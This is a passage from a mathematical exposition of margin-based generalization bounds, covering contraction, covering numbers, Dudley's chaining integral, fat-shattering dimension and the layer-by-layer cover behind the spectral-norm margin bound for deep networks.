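where h_1 and h′_1 are the values on the first example. The difference φ_1(h_1) − φ_1(h′_1) is at most ρ·|h_1 − h′_1|. The rest of the expression is the same if h and h′ trade places, so we can always name them so that h_1 ≥ h′_1 and drop the absolute value. What remains is the same expression with ρ·h_1 in place of φ_1(h_1). Repeating this for the other n − 1 examples proves the lemma.

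The functions φ_i can differ between examples, so they can depend on the labels. In the two-class case with labels −1 and 1, the ramp loss on example i is ℓ_γ(y_i·g(x_i)), which has Lipschitz constant 1/γ in g(x_i) for either label. The complexity of F_γ is therefore at most 1/γ times the complexity of the outputs. For the linear functions above, the theorem becomes

test error ≤ empirical ramp loss + 2B‖X‖/(γn) + 3·√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

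Suppose B/γ = 20, every input has norm at most 1, and n = 50,000. The complexity term is then at most 2·20/√50,000, or about 0.18. Halving it requires four times as many examples, or twice the margin γ at the same B. If B/γ exceeds about 112 at this n, the term exceeds 1 and the bound is vacuous.

The contraction should come after McDiarmid's inequality, because the reverse order makes the confidence term much larger. In their theorem for kernel classifiers, which are linear classifiers on transformed inputs, Bartlett and Mendelson apply the third step to the outputs, so their confidence term has a factor of 8/γ + 1. With B = 1, γ = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, as in the earlier example, that term alone is about 1.25. Applying the third step to the ramp losses, which lie between 0 and 1, keeps the confidence term at 0.022.

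### Choosing the margin level

The theorem holds for a margin level γ fixed in advance, but the best level depends on the margins after training. Suppose a linear classifier has ‖w‖ = 1, every input has norm at most 1, and the 50,000 training margins have the invented distribution in the second column.

| γ | Share of margins at most γ | Complexity term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.447 | 0.477 |
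| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.179 | 0.229 |
| 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.089 | 0.199 |
| 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.045 | 0.385 |

Of these four levels, 0.10 gives the best trade-off between the two terms. To pick it after seeing the data, we need the theorem to hold at all four levels at once. We ensure this by giving each level a failure probability of δ/4, which raises the confidence term from 0.022 to 0.025.

The same idea covers all levels between 0 and 1. We apply the theorem at γ_j = 2^{−j} for j = 1, 2, 3, …, with failure probability δ/(j(j+1)) at the j-th level, so that the probabilities add up to δ. Any γ in (0, 1] lies between some γ_j and 2γ_j. The ramp loss at γ_j is no larger than at γ, and a complexity term of the form C/γ_j is at most 2C/γ. The bound therefore holds for every γ at once, with the complexity term doubled and ln(j(j+1)) added to ln(2/δ). Even at γ = 0.001, where j = 10, the confidence term is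 only 0.030. A grid with smaller steps brings the factor of 2 as close to 1 as we like, but makes the logarithmic term slightly larger.

For linear classifiers, the grid over γ also removes the need to fix the bound B on ‖w‖ beforehand. Only the ratio of γ to ‖w‖ matters, so we can rescale w to length 1 and use one grid for both. If no input is longer than 1, the rescaled margins never exceed 1, so the grid only needs levels up to 1. Deep networks have several norms per layer, and Bartlett and colleagues use a grid over all of these norms, as well as ‖X‖ and γ.

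### From boosting to the general theorem

Much of the early interest in margin bounds came from a puzzle about boosting, a method that trains many simple classifiers in sequence, each concentrating on the examples that earlier ones got wrong, and then takes a weighted vote. *Boosting the Margin* (Schapire, Freund and colleagues, 1998) applied it to decision trees on a dataset of letters. The training error was zero after five trees, but the test error kept falling, from 8.4% after five trees to 3.1% after 1,000. By then the combined classifier had more than two million nodes. Guarantees based on the size of the classifier predicted that the test error would eventually rise.

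The training error could not register any further progress, but the margins could. For a vote, the margin is the weight of the votes for the correct label minus the largest weight for any other label, with all the weights adding up to 1. After five trees, 7.7% of the training examples had margins below 0.5. After 100 trees, none did. Schapire and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the test error is at most the share of training examples with margin at most γ, plus a term of order

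√((ln n · ln|H|)/(γ²n) + ln(1/δ)/n),

where |H| is the number of possible base classifiers. The number of classifiers in the vote does not appear. Their proof approximates the full vote by a small random selection of its members, which makes the relevant class finite. They considered their bounds too loose for quantitative predictions, although the bounds explained the shape of the curves.

Koltchinskii and Panchenko (2002), in *Empirical margin distributions and bounding the generalization error of combined classifiers*, replaced this kind of argument with the one used above: concentration, symmetrisation, contraction and a grid over margin levels. Their version applies to any class of real-valued functions and any Lipschitz loss that dominates the 0-1 loss. For neural networks, it improved Bartlett's 1996 bound by giving a complexity term that grows as a^L/γ, where a is again the limit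 on the sum of absolute weights into each unit. Doubling a in a three-layer network multiplies this term by 8, compared with 64 in Bartlett's bound.

They also showed that the factor 1/γ is the best possible in general. They constructed a class for which the bound fails if 1/γ is replaced by any function that grows more slowly as γ shrinks. Faster rates are possible for smaller classes. If the logarithm of the number of functions needed to approximate the class to accuracy u on the sample grows no faster than u^{−α} with α < 2, then a classifier with no training errors and smallest margin γ has a test error of order at most 1/(n^{2/(2+α)}·γ^{2α/(2+α)}), which is close to 1/n for small α.

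Bartlett and Mendelson gave the theory much of its present form in the same year. They extended it to general prediction problems, including the margin loss, and collected rules for bounding the complexity of a large class by the complexities of its parts. They also showed that such bounds are never much worse than those based on the VC dimension. The complexity term in their margin theorem, and in Koltchinskii and Panchenko's, is twice as large as the one here, because contraction adds a factor of 2 when the definition of Rademacher complexity includes an absolute value.

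### More than two classes

With k classes, the basic theorem holds unchanged, but contraction only does half of the remaining work. The ramp is a function of one number, the margin, so the lemma removes it and leaves

Rad_S(F_γ) ≤ (1/γ)·Rad_S({(x, y) ↦ M(f(x), y) : f ∈ F}).

The margin itself depends on k scores, through the maximum over the wrong classes, and the lemma only covers functions of a single number.

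One can still handle the maximum using the identity max(a, b) = ½(a + b + |a − b|). The absolute value is a 1-Lipschitz function of a − b, so contraction applies. The complexity of the maximum of two functions, each from its own class, is therefore at most the sum of the two complexities. Applying this k − 1 times bounds the complexity of the maximum of k functions by a sum of k complexities. The lecture notes *Multi-class classification*, from the Indian Institute of Science, use this to prove a margin bound with a complexity term of (4k/γ) times the complexity of the individual score functions.

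The complexity term is much larger with many classes. Suppose that each of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 has a linear score function with weight norm at most B, with B/γ = 20 and inputs of length at most 1 as before. The complexity term is then 40·20/√50,000, or about 3.6, compared with 0.18 for the single-output, two-class classifier. With 1,000 classes and the same n, the term is about 100 times larger than with ten.

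The factor k seems to come from the proof method, since the margin's Lipschitz constant in the largest-coordinate norm does not depend on k. The bound above includes it because its proof treats the k scores as separate function classes and adds up their complexities. Contraction inequalities for vector-valued functions give a smaller factor, but it still depends on k. Bartlett and colleagues avoid this dependence by approximating all the scores on the whole sample at once with a finite list and applying the ramp loss to the members of that list.

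## Covering numbers and how they bound Rademacher complexity

The finite list in the argument of Bartlett and colleagues is a cover, and the length of the shortest such list is a covering number. The Rademacher complexity of a class H depends only on the values its functions take on the sample, so we can replace each function h by the vector of its n values, (h(x_1, y_1), …, h(x_n, y_n)). These vectors form a set H_S in n-dimensional space. The set is usually infinite, but finitely many balls may still cover it.

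**Definition.** An ε-cover of H_S is a set V of vectors such that every vector in H_S lies within distance ε of some vector in V. The covering number N(ε) is the size of the smallest ε-cover in the Euclidean norm, and N_∞(ε) is the size of the smallest one in the largest-coordinate norm.

The scale ε, written without an index, is unrelated to the random signs ε_i. Many texts, including 2024 lecture notes from MIT, divide Euclidean distances by √n, so a scale of ε in those texts corresponds to √n·ε here.

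With two training examples, the value vectors are points in the plane. Suppose the functions are losses that can take any pair of values between 0 and 1, so H_S is the whole unit square. A ball in the largest-coordinate norm is itself a square, and four squares of half-width ¼ cover H_S exactly. In the Euclidean norm the balls are discs. Four discs of radius ¼ have a total area of 0.79, too little to cover a square of area 1, but nine discs in a three-by-three grid are enough. If every function instead has the same loss on both examples, H_S is only the diagonal of the square, and two squares or three discs cover it. With n examples, at scale ¼ in the largest-coordinate norm, covering the unrestricted class takes 2ⁿ balls, while covering the restricted class still takes two.

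The largest coordinate of a vector is at most its length, which is at most √n times the largest coordinate. Hence

N(√n·ε) ≤ N_∞(ε) ≤ N(ε).

If the functions take only the values 0 and 1, a ball of radius ε < ½ in the largest-coordinate norm contains at most one vector in H_S. N_∞(ε) is then the number of vectors in H_S, so covering numbers extend the old method of counting labellings to real-valued functions.

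One could also ask for a finite list that approximates every function to within ε at all possible inputs, not only on the sample. Kakade's *Uniform and Empirical Covering Numbers* shows that such a list gives a guarantee without Rademacher complexity, by applying the bound for finite classes to the list and adding 2ε for the approximation. But the list may not exist. For example, the nondecreasing functions from the real line to [0, 1] include all step functions that jump from 0 to 1. Two of these that jump at different places differ by 1 somewhere, so no finite list comes within less than ½ of all of them. On n sample points, the same class has a finite cover. We can divide the range into levels spaced ε apart and record the first sample point at which the function passes each level, which leaves about n^{1/ε} possibilities.

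### Massart's lemma

For a finite set of vectors, the following bound takes the place of the union bound used for finite classes.

**Lemma (Massart).** If V contains N vectors, none longer than r, then E max_{v ∈ V} Σ ε_i v_i ≤ r·√(2 ln N).

To prove it, take any s > 0 and write Z for the maximum. The exponential function is convex, so exp(s·E Z) ≤ E exp(s·Z). The largest of N positive numbers is at most their sum, so E exp(s·Z) is at most the sum over V of E exp(s·Σ ε_i v_i). The signs are independent, so each of these expectations is a product of factors ½(e^{s·v_i} + e^{−s·v_i}). Comparing power series shows that each factor is at most exp(s²v_i²/2), which makes the product at most exp(s²r²/2). Altogether exp(s·E Z) ≤ N·exp(s²r²/2), and taking logarithms gives

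E Z ≤ (ln N)/s + s·r²/2.

The choice s = √(2 ln N)/r makes the right-hand side r·√(2 ln N).

For losses between 0 and 1, no value vector is longer than √n. Subtracting ½ from every loss halves this bound, and it leaves the complexity unchanged because adding a fixed function to every member of a class does not change the class's complexity. With r = √n/2, the lemma bounds the Rademacher complexity of N functions by √((ln N)/(2n)), which is 0.012 for a million functions and 50,000 examples.

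### One scale

For an infinite class of losses between 0 and 1, fix a scale ε and a smallest Euclidean ε-cover V. If a vector in V has a coordinate outside [0, 1], we can move it to the nearer end of the interval, which brings the vector no further from any value vector. For each value vector h, let v be its nearest element of V and split the sum:

Σ ε_i h_i = Σ ε_i (h_i − v_i) + Σ ε_i v_i.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the first part is at most √n·ε, because the vector of signs has length √n. Massart's lemma takes care of the second part. Dividing by n gives

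Rad_S(H) ≤ ε/√n + √((ln N(ε))/(2n)).

A fine cover makes the first term small and the second large. The interesting case for networks is ln N(ε) ≤ R/ε² with R = c·n for some constant c, since the cover in the next section has this form when the inputs have bounded length. The bound becomes ε/√n + √(c/2)/ε. It is smallest when the two terms are equal, at ε = (cn/2)^{1/4}, and there it is

2·(c/2)^{1/4}·n^{−1/4}.

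Halving this bound takes sixteen times as many examples, compared with four times for the linear classifiers of the last section. Much of this slow rate comes from the method. Massart's lemma uses only the number of vectors, N(ε), and their maximum length, which can be up to √n/2. It takes no account of how close the vectors are to each other, although most vectors in a fine cover lie close to others and so have nearly the same sums when their entries are multiplied by the random signs.

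### Chaining

Richard Dudley's remedy, introduced in 1967 for Gaussian processes, is to approximate each value vector through a sequence of finer and finer covers. Finer covers contain more vectors, but the steps between successive approximations are shorter.

*Step 1 (successive covers).* Let r_0 = √n/2 and r_j = r_0/2^j. Let V_0 contain only the centre (½, …, ½), which is within r_0 of every value vector. For j ≥ 1, let V_j be a smallest r_j-cover of H_S.

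*Step 2: telescoping.* Given a value vector h, let v_j be the element of V_j nearest to it. For any final level J,

h = v_0 + (v_1 − v_0) + (v_2 − v_1) + ⋯ + (v_J − v_{J−1}) + (h − v_J).

*Step 3 (first and last terms).* The vector v_0 is the same for every h, so its inner product with the random signs has mean zero and contributes nothing. The remainder h − v_J has length at most r_J and contributes at most √n·r_J, as in the one-scale argument.

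*Step 4: Massart's lemma on each link.* Both v_j and v_{j−1} are close to h, so the link between them has length at most r_j + r_{j−1} = 3r_j. Each link joins an element of V_j to an element of V_{j−1}, so there are at most N(r_j)² different links at level j. By Massart's lemma they contribute at most

3r_j·√(2 ln N(r_j)²) = 6r_j·√(ln N(r_j)).

*Step 5: from a sum to an integral.* Since r_j = 2(r_j − r_{j+1}), the contribution of level j is 12·(r_j − r_{j+1})·√(ln N(r_j)). This is 12 times the area of a rectangle that stands on the interval from r_{j+1} to r_j. The covering number can only grow as the scale shrinks, so the rectangle fits under the curve √(ln N(t)). Adding the levels gives at most 12 times the area under the curve from r_{J+1} to r_1 = √n/4. For a cut-off α, stop at the last J with r_{J+1} ≥ α, which makes r_J less than 4α. After division by n, the result is Dudley's entropy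 integral:

Rad_S(H) ≤ 4α/√n + (12/n)·∫_α^{√n/4} √(ln N(t)) dt, for every α between 0 and √n/4.

Bartlett and colleagues prove a version of this in their Lemma A.5, assuming that the zero function belongs to the class. They need this because they allow a cover to contain only members of the set it covers, and their coarsest cover is the zero vector alone. For the ramp-loss class F_γ, the assumption means that some permitted network has a margin of at least γ on every training example. Such a network may not exist if the limits on the weights are tight or the labels are random.

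The repair is easy because the starting vector does not need to come from the class. Step 3 requires only that it be the same for every function. Kakade, in *Dudley's Theorem and Packing Numbers*, starts from the zero vector without requiring that any function produce it. The centre of the cube, used above, works just as well and halves the starting distance. The finer covers can still consist of members of the class, as the construction for networks in the next section requires, and the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues remains true.

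### What chaining gains

Now insert ln N(t) ≤ R/t² with R = c·n into the integral. The integral of √R/t is a logarithm, so the bound is

4α/√n + 12·√(c/n)·ln(√n/(4α)).

Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives α = 3√c, and then

Rad_S(H) ≤ 12·√(c/n)·(1 + ln(√n/(12√c))),

provided that n is at least 144c. The rate is n^{−1/2} times a logarithm. The logarithm has a simple origin in Step 4. At scale r_j the length of the links is proportional to r_j and √(ln N(r_j)) to 1/r_j, so every level contributes the same amount, 6√R, and the total is proportional to the number of levels.

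The constants matter as well as the rate. Here are both bounds for c = 1:

| n | One scale | Chaining |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.112 | 0.211 |
| 5,000,000 | 0.036 | 0.033 |
| 500,000,000 | 0.011 | 0.005 |

At the size of CIFAR-10 the cruder argument gives the smaller bound, because the factor 12 outweighs the better rate until n/c reaches about 3.5 million. The choice of α matters too. Bartlett and colleagues avoid optimising it by taking α = 1/n, which replaces the bracket with about 1.5·ln n and, for c = 1 and n = 50,000, raises the bound from 0.211 to 0.87. The constants in theorems proved this way are therefore a poor guide to the true size of the complexity, and comparisons between such theorems usually concern how the bounds scale.

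The gain from chaining depends on how quickly the covers grow as ε shrinks. The MIT notes compare the two methods when ln N(ε) is of order (√n/ε)^p. Using a single scale gives the rate n^{−1/(2+p)} for every p. Chaining gives n^{−1/2} when p < 2, which is the rate for a single function fixed in advance, and n^{−1/p} when p > 2. For the non-decreasing functions, where p = 1 up to a logarithm, Kakade gets a bound of order ((ln n)/n)^{1/3} from a single scale and √((ln n)/n) from chaining. Networks with limits on their weights and linear functions of bounded norm both have p = 2, the boundary between the two chaining rates.

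Chaining also improves the bound for classes of finite VC dimension. A class of 0-1 functions with VC dimension D has at most about (en/D)^D value vectors, so Massart's lemma alone gives a complexity bound of order √(D·ln(n/D)/n). A theorem of David Haussler bounds the Euclidean covering number at scale √n·ε by a constant, which depends on D, times ε^{−2D}, for every n. With these covers, the integral gives a bound of order √(D/n), without the logarithm.

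For linear functions, the direct calculation in the previous section gives a better bound than chaining, which has the same rate but an extra logarithmic factor and a larger constant. Covers are useful when there is no formula for the supremum, as with deep networks, or when the losses depend on several outputs.

### Passing a cover through the ramp loss

The ramp-loss class F_γ has both difficulties, and covers handle them in one step.

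Collect the scores of a network f on the training inputs in an n × k matrix, with f(x_i) as its i-th row. Suppose that we have an ε-cover of all these score matrices in the Frobenius norm, which is the Euclidean norm of the nk entries. For each f, the cover then contains a matrix whose rows v_1, …, v_n satisfy

Σ ‖f(x_i) − v_i‖² ≤ ε².

As a function of the scores, the ramp loss is 2/γ-Lipschitz in the largest-coordinate norm, so replacing f(x_i) by v_i changes the i-th loss by at most (2/γ)·‖f(x_i) − v_i‖. Squaring and adding over the examples shows that the two vectors of losses are at most 2ε/γ apart. So if we apply the ramp loss, with the training labels, to every matrix in the cover, we get a cover of F_γ at scale 2ε/γ that has no more elements than the original:

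N(F_γ, 2ε/γ) ≤ N(score matrices, ε).

Golikov takes the same step for a single output, where the factor is 1/γ instead of 2/γ.

The factor 2/γ does not depend on the number of classes, so this step avoids the factor k that came with contraction. The number of classes can still affect the size of the cover of the score matrices, to a degree that depends on how the cover is built. The same argument works in the largest-coordinate norm. If a cover approximates all nk scores to within η, the losses computed from it approximate all n losses to within 2η/γ. Later results use this to reduce the dependence on k.

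A smaller margin γ requires a finer cover of the scores. Suppose we want to cover the ramp losses to a root-mean-square accuracy of 0.1 over the sample. For γ = 2, a cover of the scores with the same accuracy is enough. For γ = 0.2, we need an accuracy of 0.01, which takes a larger cover.

Suppose now that the score matrices satisfy ln N(ε) ≤ C²/ε², where C depends on the size of the weights and the data. Then the class F_γ satisfies ln N(t) ≤ R/t² with R = 4C²/γ². Substituting this into the chaining bound, and writing q = 24C/(γn), we get

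Rad_S(F_γ) ≤ q·(1 + ln(1/q)) whenever q ≤ 1.

This is where the factor 1/γ in the margin bound comes from. With C/γ = 100 and n = 50,000, q is 0.048 and the complexity is at most 0.19. The basic theorem adds twice this bound, about 0.39, to the empirical margin error. Halving γ raises the bound on the complexity from 0.19 to 0.32. Replacing 2/γ with the sharper Euclidean constant √2/γ from Tsuzuku and colleagues' lemma would reduce the factor of 24 to 17. A margin bound for deep networks now needs only a value of C, which the next section derives by covering the network layer by layer.

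### How much a cover can overestimate

Dudley's integral bounds the Rademacher complexity from above. To see how much it can overshoot, we need an inequality in the other direction, and Sudakov's inequality provides one. Replace the random signs with independent standard normal variables g_i. Then, for some universal constant c₀ > 0 and every scale t,

E sup_h Σ g_i h_i ≥ c₀·t·√(ln N(t)).

The proof uses the fact that a set with a large covering number N(t) at scale t contains many points more than t apart. We can find them by repeatedly adding a point that is more than t from all earlier ones. When no more fit, the chosen points form a t-cover, so there are at least N(t) of them. The sums for these points are normal variables, and the difference between any two has a standard deviation of more than t. By a comparison theorem for normal variables, their expected maximum is at least that of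 N(t) independent normal variables whose differences have standard deviation t, which is of order t·√(ln N(t)).

The MIT notes compare the two inequalities on a plot of √(ln N(t)) against t. Dudley's bound is proportional to the area under the curve, and Sudakov's is proportional to the area of the largest rectangle that fits under it with a corner at the origin. When ln N(t) = R/t², every rectangle with its opposite corner on the curve has area √R, while the area under the curve is √R times a logarithm. When the variables are normal, chaining therefore loses at most that logarithm and a constant factor.

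For random signs the lower bound is weaker by a factor of √(ln n):

Rad_S(H) ≥ (c₁/√(ln n))·sup_t t·√(ln N(t))/n,

with another universal constant c₁. A small example shows that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. Let H contain n functions, each with loss 1 on its own training example and 0 on all others. The largest sum Σ ε_i h_i is 1 unless all the signs are negative. Yet no ball of radius less than 0.7 contains two of the value vectors, so N(t) = n at those scales and t·√(ln N(t)) reaches about 0.7·√(ln n), which is larger than any constant for large n. Covering numbers and Rademacher complexity thus agree only up to powers of ln n, and this holds for F_γ as for any other class of losses between 0 and 1. If the Rademacher complexity of a class is small, its covers cannot be very large.

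### The fat-shattering dimension

Bartlett's 1996 theorem for networks used the fat-shattering dimension fat(γ) instead of covering numbers or Rademacher complexity. This is the largest number of points that can each be given a level so that, for every way of choosing above or below at each point, some function in the class lies at least γ on the chosen side of every level. If this is possible on the whole sample, then for every draw of signs some function lies at least γ above the level where the sign is +1 and at least γ below it where the sign is −1. The levels are fixed before the signs are drawn, so their contribution averages to zero, and the Rademacher complexity is at least γ.

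A bound on the dimension also limits the size of covers. Mendelson and Vershynin proved that, for functions with values between −1 and 1,

ln N(√n·ε) ≤ c·fat(ε/c)·ln(c/ε)

for a universal constant c. One can therefore bound the dimension, turn it into a cover, and apply Dudley's integral. Rudelson and Vershynin later showed that the logarithm can be dropped inside the integral.

The fat-shattering dimension can be small even when the number of weights is large. For linear functions w·x with ‖w‖ ≤ 1 and inputs of length at most 1, it is at most 4/γ² at scale γ, regardless of the number of input coordinates d. The proof in the MIT notes uses the perceptron, a learning algorithm that adds or subtracts the current input from its weight vector after each mistake. If some w of length at most 1 separates the data with margin γ, the perceptron makes at most 1/γ² mistakes. Suppose the class fat-shatters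 m points with all levels at zero. We can show the points to the perceptron one by one and choose each label to contradict its prediction, so it makes m mistakes. Because the class can produce every combination of labels with margin γ, some w separates the points with that margin, and m is therefore at most 1/γ². Allowing levels other than zero raises the bound to 4/γ².

For this class, using the fat-shattering dimension gives ln N(√n·ε) of order (1/ε²)·ln(1/ε), which again has the form R/ε² up to a logarithmic factor. More recent proofs for deep networks instead construct the cover directly, so that the construction can use the norms of whole weight matrices.

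### The proofs in Lean

The computer-checked library of Sonoda and colleagues, which supplied the symmetrisation step and McDiarmid's inequality, also contains Massart's lemma, covering numbers on a sample and Dudley's integral. Its version of the integral has the same constants, 4 and 12, and does not assume that the zero function is in the class. This integral bounds the Rademacher complexity without absolute values, which is the definition used here. The library's main theorem on the gap between training and test averages uses the definition with absolute values, so it also has separate lemmas to convert between the two. Textbooks often assume that a class contains the negative of each of its functions, which makes the two definitions equal. The library's worked examples include bounds for linear functions whose weights have a bounded Euclidean norm or a bounded sum of absolute values.

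The proof from there to a margin bound for networks is incomplete. Sonoda and colleagues list the contraction inequality for Lipschitz losses and covering estimates for common kinds of model as future work. Transferring a cover through the ramp loss should be a short addition, since it needs only the Lipschitz property and a sum of squares, but covers of deep networks would take more work.

The project took more than two years, mostly by hand, with AI helping on routine rewriting from mid-2025. In a separate project, Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026), in *AI4SLT*, formalised Dudley's integral for the wider family of sub-Gaussian processes, which includes sums with random signs and with normal variables. The AI agent Claude Code wrote the detailed proofs from human plans, and the roughly 30,000 lines took about 500 hours of supervised work. They wanted sharper error rates for least-squares regression,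 where one can consider only functions close to the best one, whereas the margin bounds here have to hold for the whole class.

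## Covering a whole network: the spectral-norm margin bound

Bartlett and colleagues cover the score matrices of a deep network one layer at a time. This gives the bound ln N(ε) ≤ C²/ε², where, up to a logarithm of the width, C is ‖X‖ times the spectral complexity R_A, a number computed from the weights.

### The theorem

Take activation functions φ_i with Lipschitz constants ρ_i and φ_i(0) = 0, such as the ReLU and max-pooling. Before seeing the data, fix reference matrices M_1, …, M_L of the same shapes as the weight matrices. The spectral complexity is

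R_A = (∏_i ρ_i‖A_i‖_σ) · (Σ_i (‖A_iᵀ − M_iᵀ‖_{2,1} / ‖A_i‖_σ)^{2/3})^{3/2}.

**Theorem (Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky).** With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, every network f with weights A_1, …, A_L and every γ > 0 satisfy

test error ≤ (share of training examples with margin at most γ) + Õ(‖X‖·R_A·ln(W)/(γn) + √(ln(1/δ)/n)).

The symbol Õ hides constants and logarithms, including a factor of ln n. They are large, as a worked example below will show.

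The first factor of R_A is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. The second is a correction that combines one ratio per layer. Each row of A_i holds the incoming weights of one unit, so ‖A_iᵀ − M_iᵀ‖_{2,1} is the total distance between the units' weight vectors and their references. Dividing by the spectral norm makes the ratio independent of the layer's scale when M_i = 0. If all L ratios equal r, the correction is L^{3/2}·r.

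For example, the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) has spectral norm 6.71, and its row lengths sum to 9.40, so the ratio of the sum to the spectral norm is 1.40. For a two-layer ReLU network that uses this matrix in both layers, with M_i = 0, the first factor of R_A is 45 and the correction is 2^{3/2}·1.40 = 3.96, so R_A is about 178. Doubling the last matrix doubles both R_A and the margins.

With M_i = 0 the ratio lies between 1, for a matrix with a single nonzero row, and W, for the W × W identity matrix. R_A is therefore at least L^{3/2} times the product of the spectral norms (Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir, 2017, *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*). Even if that product and the margin stay constant, the bound becomes vacuous once L reaches the order of n^{1/3}, which is 37 layers for 50,000 examples. Yang (2019), in *ECE543 Project Paper*, claims that multiplying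 the product into the sum removes the factor L^{3/2}, but every term of the new sum is still at least the product to the power 2/3, so the factor remains. For transformers, earlier norm-based bounds grow with depth as C^L·L^{3/2}, where the factor C^L compounds across layers, and *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers* (2026) reduces this dependence to √L.

Reference matrices can also lower the correction, because a layer that stays close to M_i can have a ratio below 1. The simplest choice of M_i is zero. For residual networks, in which each layer adds a change to its input, Bartlett and colleagues suggest the identity matrix. The initial weights are also allowed, since they are set before training. A network that ends exactly at its reference has R_A = 0, which matches the Rademacher complexity of a single fixed function. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse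 Neural Networks* notes that the bound improves most when training changes only a few weights.

### Maurey's sampling lemma

The proof starts from a method for approximating a sum of many terms by a sum of few. Gilles Pisier published the method in 1980 and credited it to Bernard Maurey.

**Lemma (Maurey).** Let U = Σ α_i V_i, where the V_i are vectors of length at most 1 and the weights α_i ≥ 0 sum to β. For every positive integer T, we can choose T of the vectors, with repeats allowed, so that β times their average is within β/√T of U.

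To prove this, pick T vectors at random, independently, choosing V_i with probability α_i/β each time. Multiply each by β and call the results Y_1, …, Y_T. Each Y_t has mean Σ (α_i/β)·βV_i = U, so the average Ȳ also has mean U. In the expansion of E‖Ȳ − U‖² the cross terms vanish, because the draws are independent. What remains is

E‖Ȳ − U‖² = (1/T)·(E‖Y_1‖² − ‖U‖²) ≤ β²/T.

Some outcome of the draw must do at least as well as the average outcome, which proves the lemma.

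The lemma's error bound does not depend on the dimension. For example, the vector whose 1,000 entries are all 1/1,000 is a weighted sum of the 1,000 coordinate vectors with β = 1. By the lemma, some average of 100 coordinate vectors is within 0.1 of it, and 100 would also be enough with a million coordinates. The lemma also gives a cover, because N vectors have at most N^T averages of T draws, and every U with total weight β is close to one of them.

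### Covering one layer

The rows of X are the examples, so a layer multiplies X on the right by the transpose of its weight matrix. We call this transpose A. It is a d × m matrix whose columns are the weight vectors of the layer's m units.

**Lemma.** The set of all products XA with ‖A‖_{2,1} ≤ a has a cover in the Frobenius norm with

ln N(ε) ≤ (a²‖X‖²/ε²)·ln(2dm).

The proof writes XA as a weighted sum of simple pieces. Let c_i be the length of the i-th column of X, which holds the i-th input coordinate of all n examples. For each i and j, take the n × m matrix that has this column, rescaled to length 1, in position j and zeros elsewhere. Together with their negatives, these are 2dm matrices of Frobenius norm 1 (or 0, if the column is zero). XA is the sum of them with weights c_i·|A_ij|, using the negative piece where A_ij < 0. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, applied to each column of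 A in turn, the total weight is

Σ_j Σ_i c_i|A_ij| ≤ Σ_j ‖X‖·(length of column j of A) = ‖X‖·‖A‖_{2,1} ≤ a‖X‖.

If the total weight is less than a‖X‖, we can add equal weight to a piece and its negative until the total equals a‖X‖, without changing the sum. Maurey's lemma with β = a‖X‖ then gives an error of at most ε when T is a²‖X‖²/ε² rounded up, and there are at most (2dm)^T averages of T pieces.

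The rounding matters when T is small. Bartlett and colleagues later drop it without comment, which is harmless. If we multiply each average by T/(T + 1), the expected squared error is at most β²/(T + 1), so one fewer draw is enough and the bound holds without rounding up.

Suppose d = m = 1,000, a = 10, and X holds 50,000 inputs of length 1. Covering the layer's outputs to a root-mean-square accuracy of 0.1 per example means ε² = 500, so T is 10,000 and the logarithm of the size of the cover is about 145,000. By comparison, a list that allowed each of the million weights only two values would have a log size of 693,000.

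With a bound on the (2,1) norm of A, m appears only inside the logarithm. A bound on the Frobenius norm would also work, but it would multiply the log size of the cover by m. The general lemma in Bartlett and colleagues allows other pairs of norms for X and A, but Yang argues that only the pair used here is useful for the induction that follows.

The averages in Maurey's lemma can correspond to matrices that violate the limit on the (2,1) norm. For instance, a single draw from a short column of X corresponds to one very large weight. Bartlett and colleagues and Yang both treat the averages as members of the class, and the induction relies on this to bound the size of a layer's outputs. Replacing every average with a nearby member of the class would close this gap but double ε. Projecting the averages onto the set of permitted products XA avoids the doubling. This set is closed and convex,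 even with a limit on the spectral norm added, and moving a point to the nearest point of a closed convex set never takes it further from any member of the set. The projected averages are therefore a cover of the same size at the same scale ε.

### Passing the cover through the layers

Let Z_i be the outputs of layer i on all the training inputs, one row per example, so that Z_0 = X and Z_i = φ_i(Z_{i−1}A_iᵀ). Consider all networks with

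‖A_i‖_σ ≤ s_i and ‖A_iᵀ − M_iᵀ‖_{2,1} ≤ b_i for every layer i.

We build the cover layer by layer, starting with X, which needs no approximation. Given a finite list of approximations Ẑ_{i−1} to the possible outputs of layer i − 1, we use the matrix lemma to cover the products Ẑ_{i−1}A_iᵀ for each Ẑ_{i−1} at some scale ε_i, and apply φ_i to every element of the cover. The union of the resulting covers approximates the possible outputs of layer i. Its size is at most the size of the previous list times the size of the largest of these covers, so the log sizes add up over the layers.

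Errors grow as follows. Let Ẑ_i be the approximation to Z_i, built from a cover element V within ε_i of Ẑ_{i−1}A_iᵀ. Then

‖Z_i − Ẑ_i‖ ≤ ρ_i‖Z_{i−1}A_iᵀ − V‖
≤ ρ_i(‖(Z_{i−1} − Ẑ_{i−1})A_iᵀ‖ + ‖Ẑ_{i−1}A_iᵀ − V‖)
≤ ρ_i s_i‖Z_{i−1} − Ẑ_{i−1}‖ + ρ_i ε_i.

The old error grows by a factor of at most ρ_i s_i and a new error of at most ρ_i ε_i joins it. By the last layer, the error made at layer i has passed through all the later layers, so it contributes at most

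e_i = ε_i·ρ_i·∏_{j>i} ρ_j s_j,

and the total error in the score matrix is at most e_1 + ⋯ + e_L. This is where the spectral norms come from. They limit how far a layer can stretch the errors it receives.

The size of the cover at layer i depends on the size of its input, ‖Ẑ_{i−1}‖. Because φ_j(0) = 0, a layer stretches its input by at most ρ_j s_j, so ‖Ẑ_{i−1}‖ is at most ‖X‖ times the product of ρ_j s_j over the earlier layers. This uses the projection, since an approximation built from matrices outside the class could be much larger. The reference matrix only shifts the set to be covered. Writing A_i = M_i + D_i, the products Ẑ_{i−1}A_iᵀ are Ẑ_{i−1}M_iᵀ, which is fixed, plus Ẑ_{i−1}D_iᵀ, where D_iᵀ has (2,1) norm at most b_i. The log size of the cover at layer i is therefore at most

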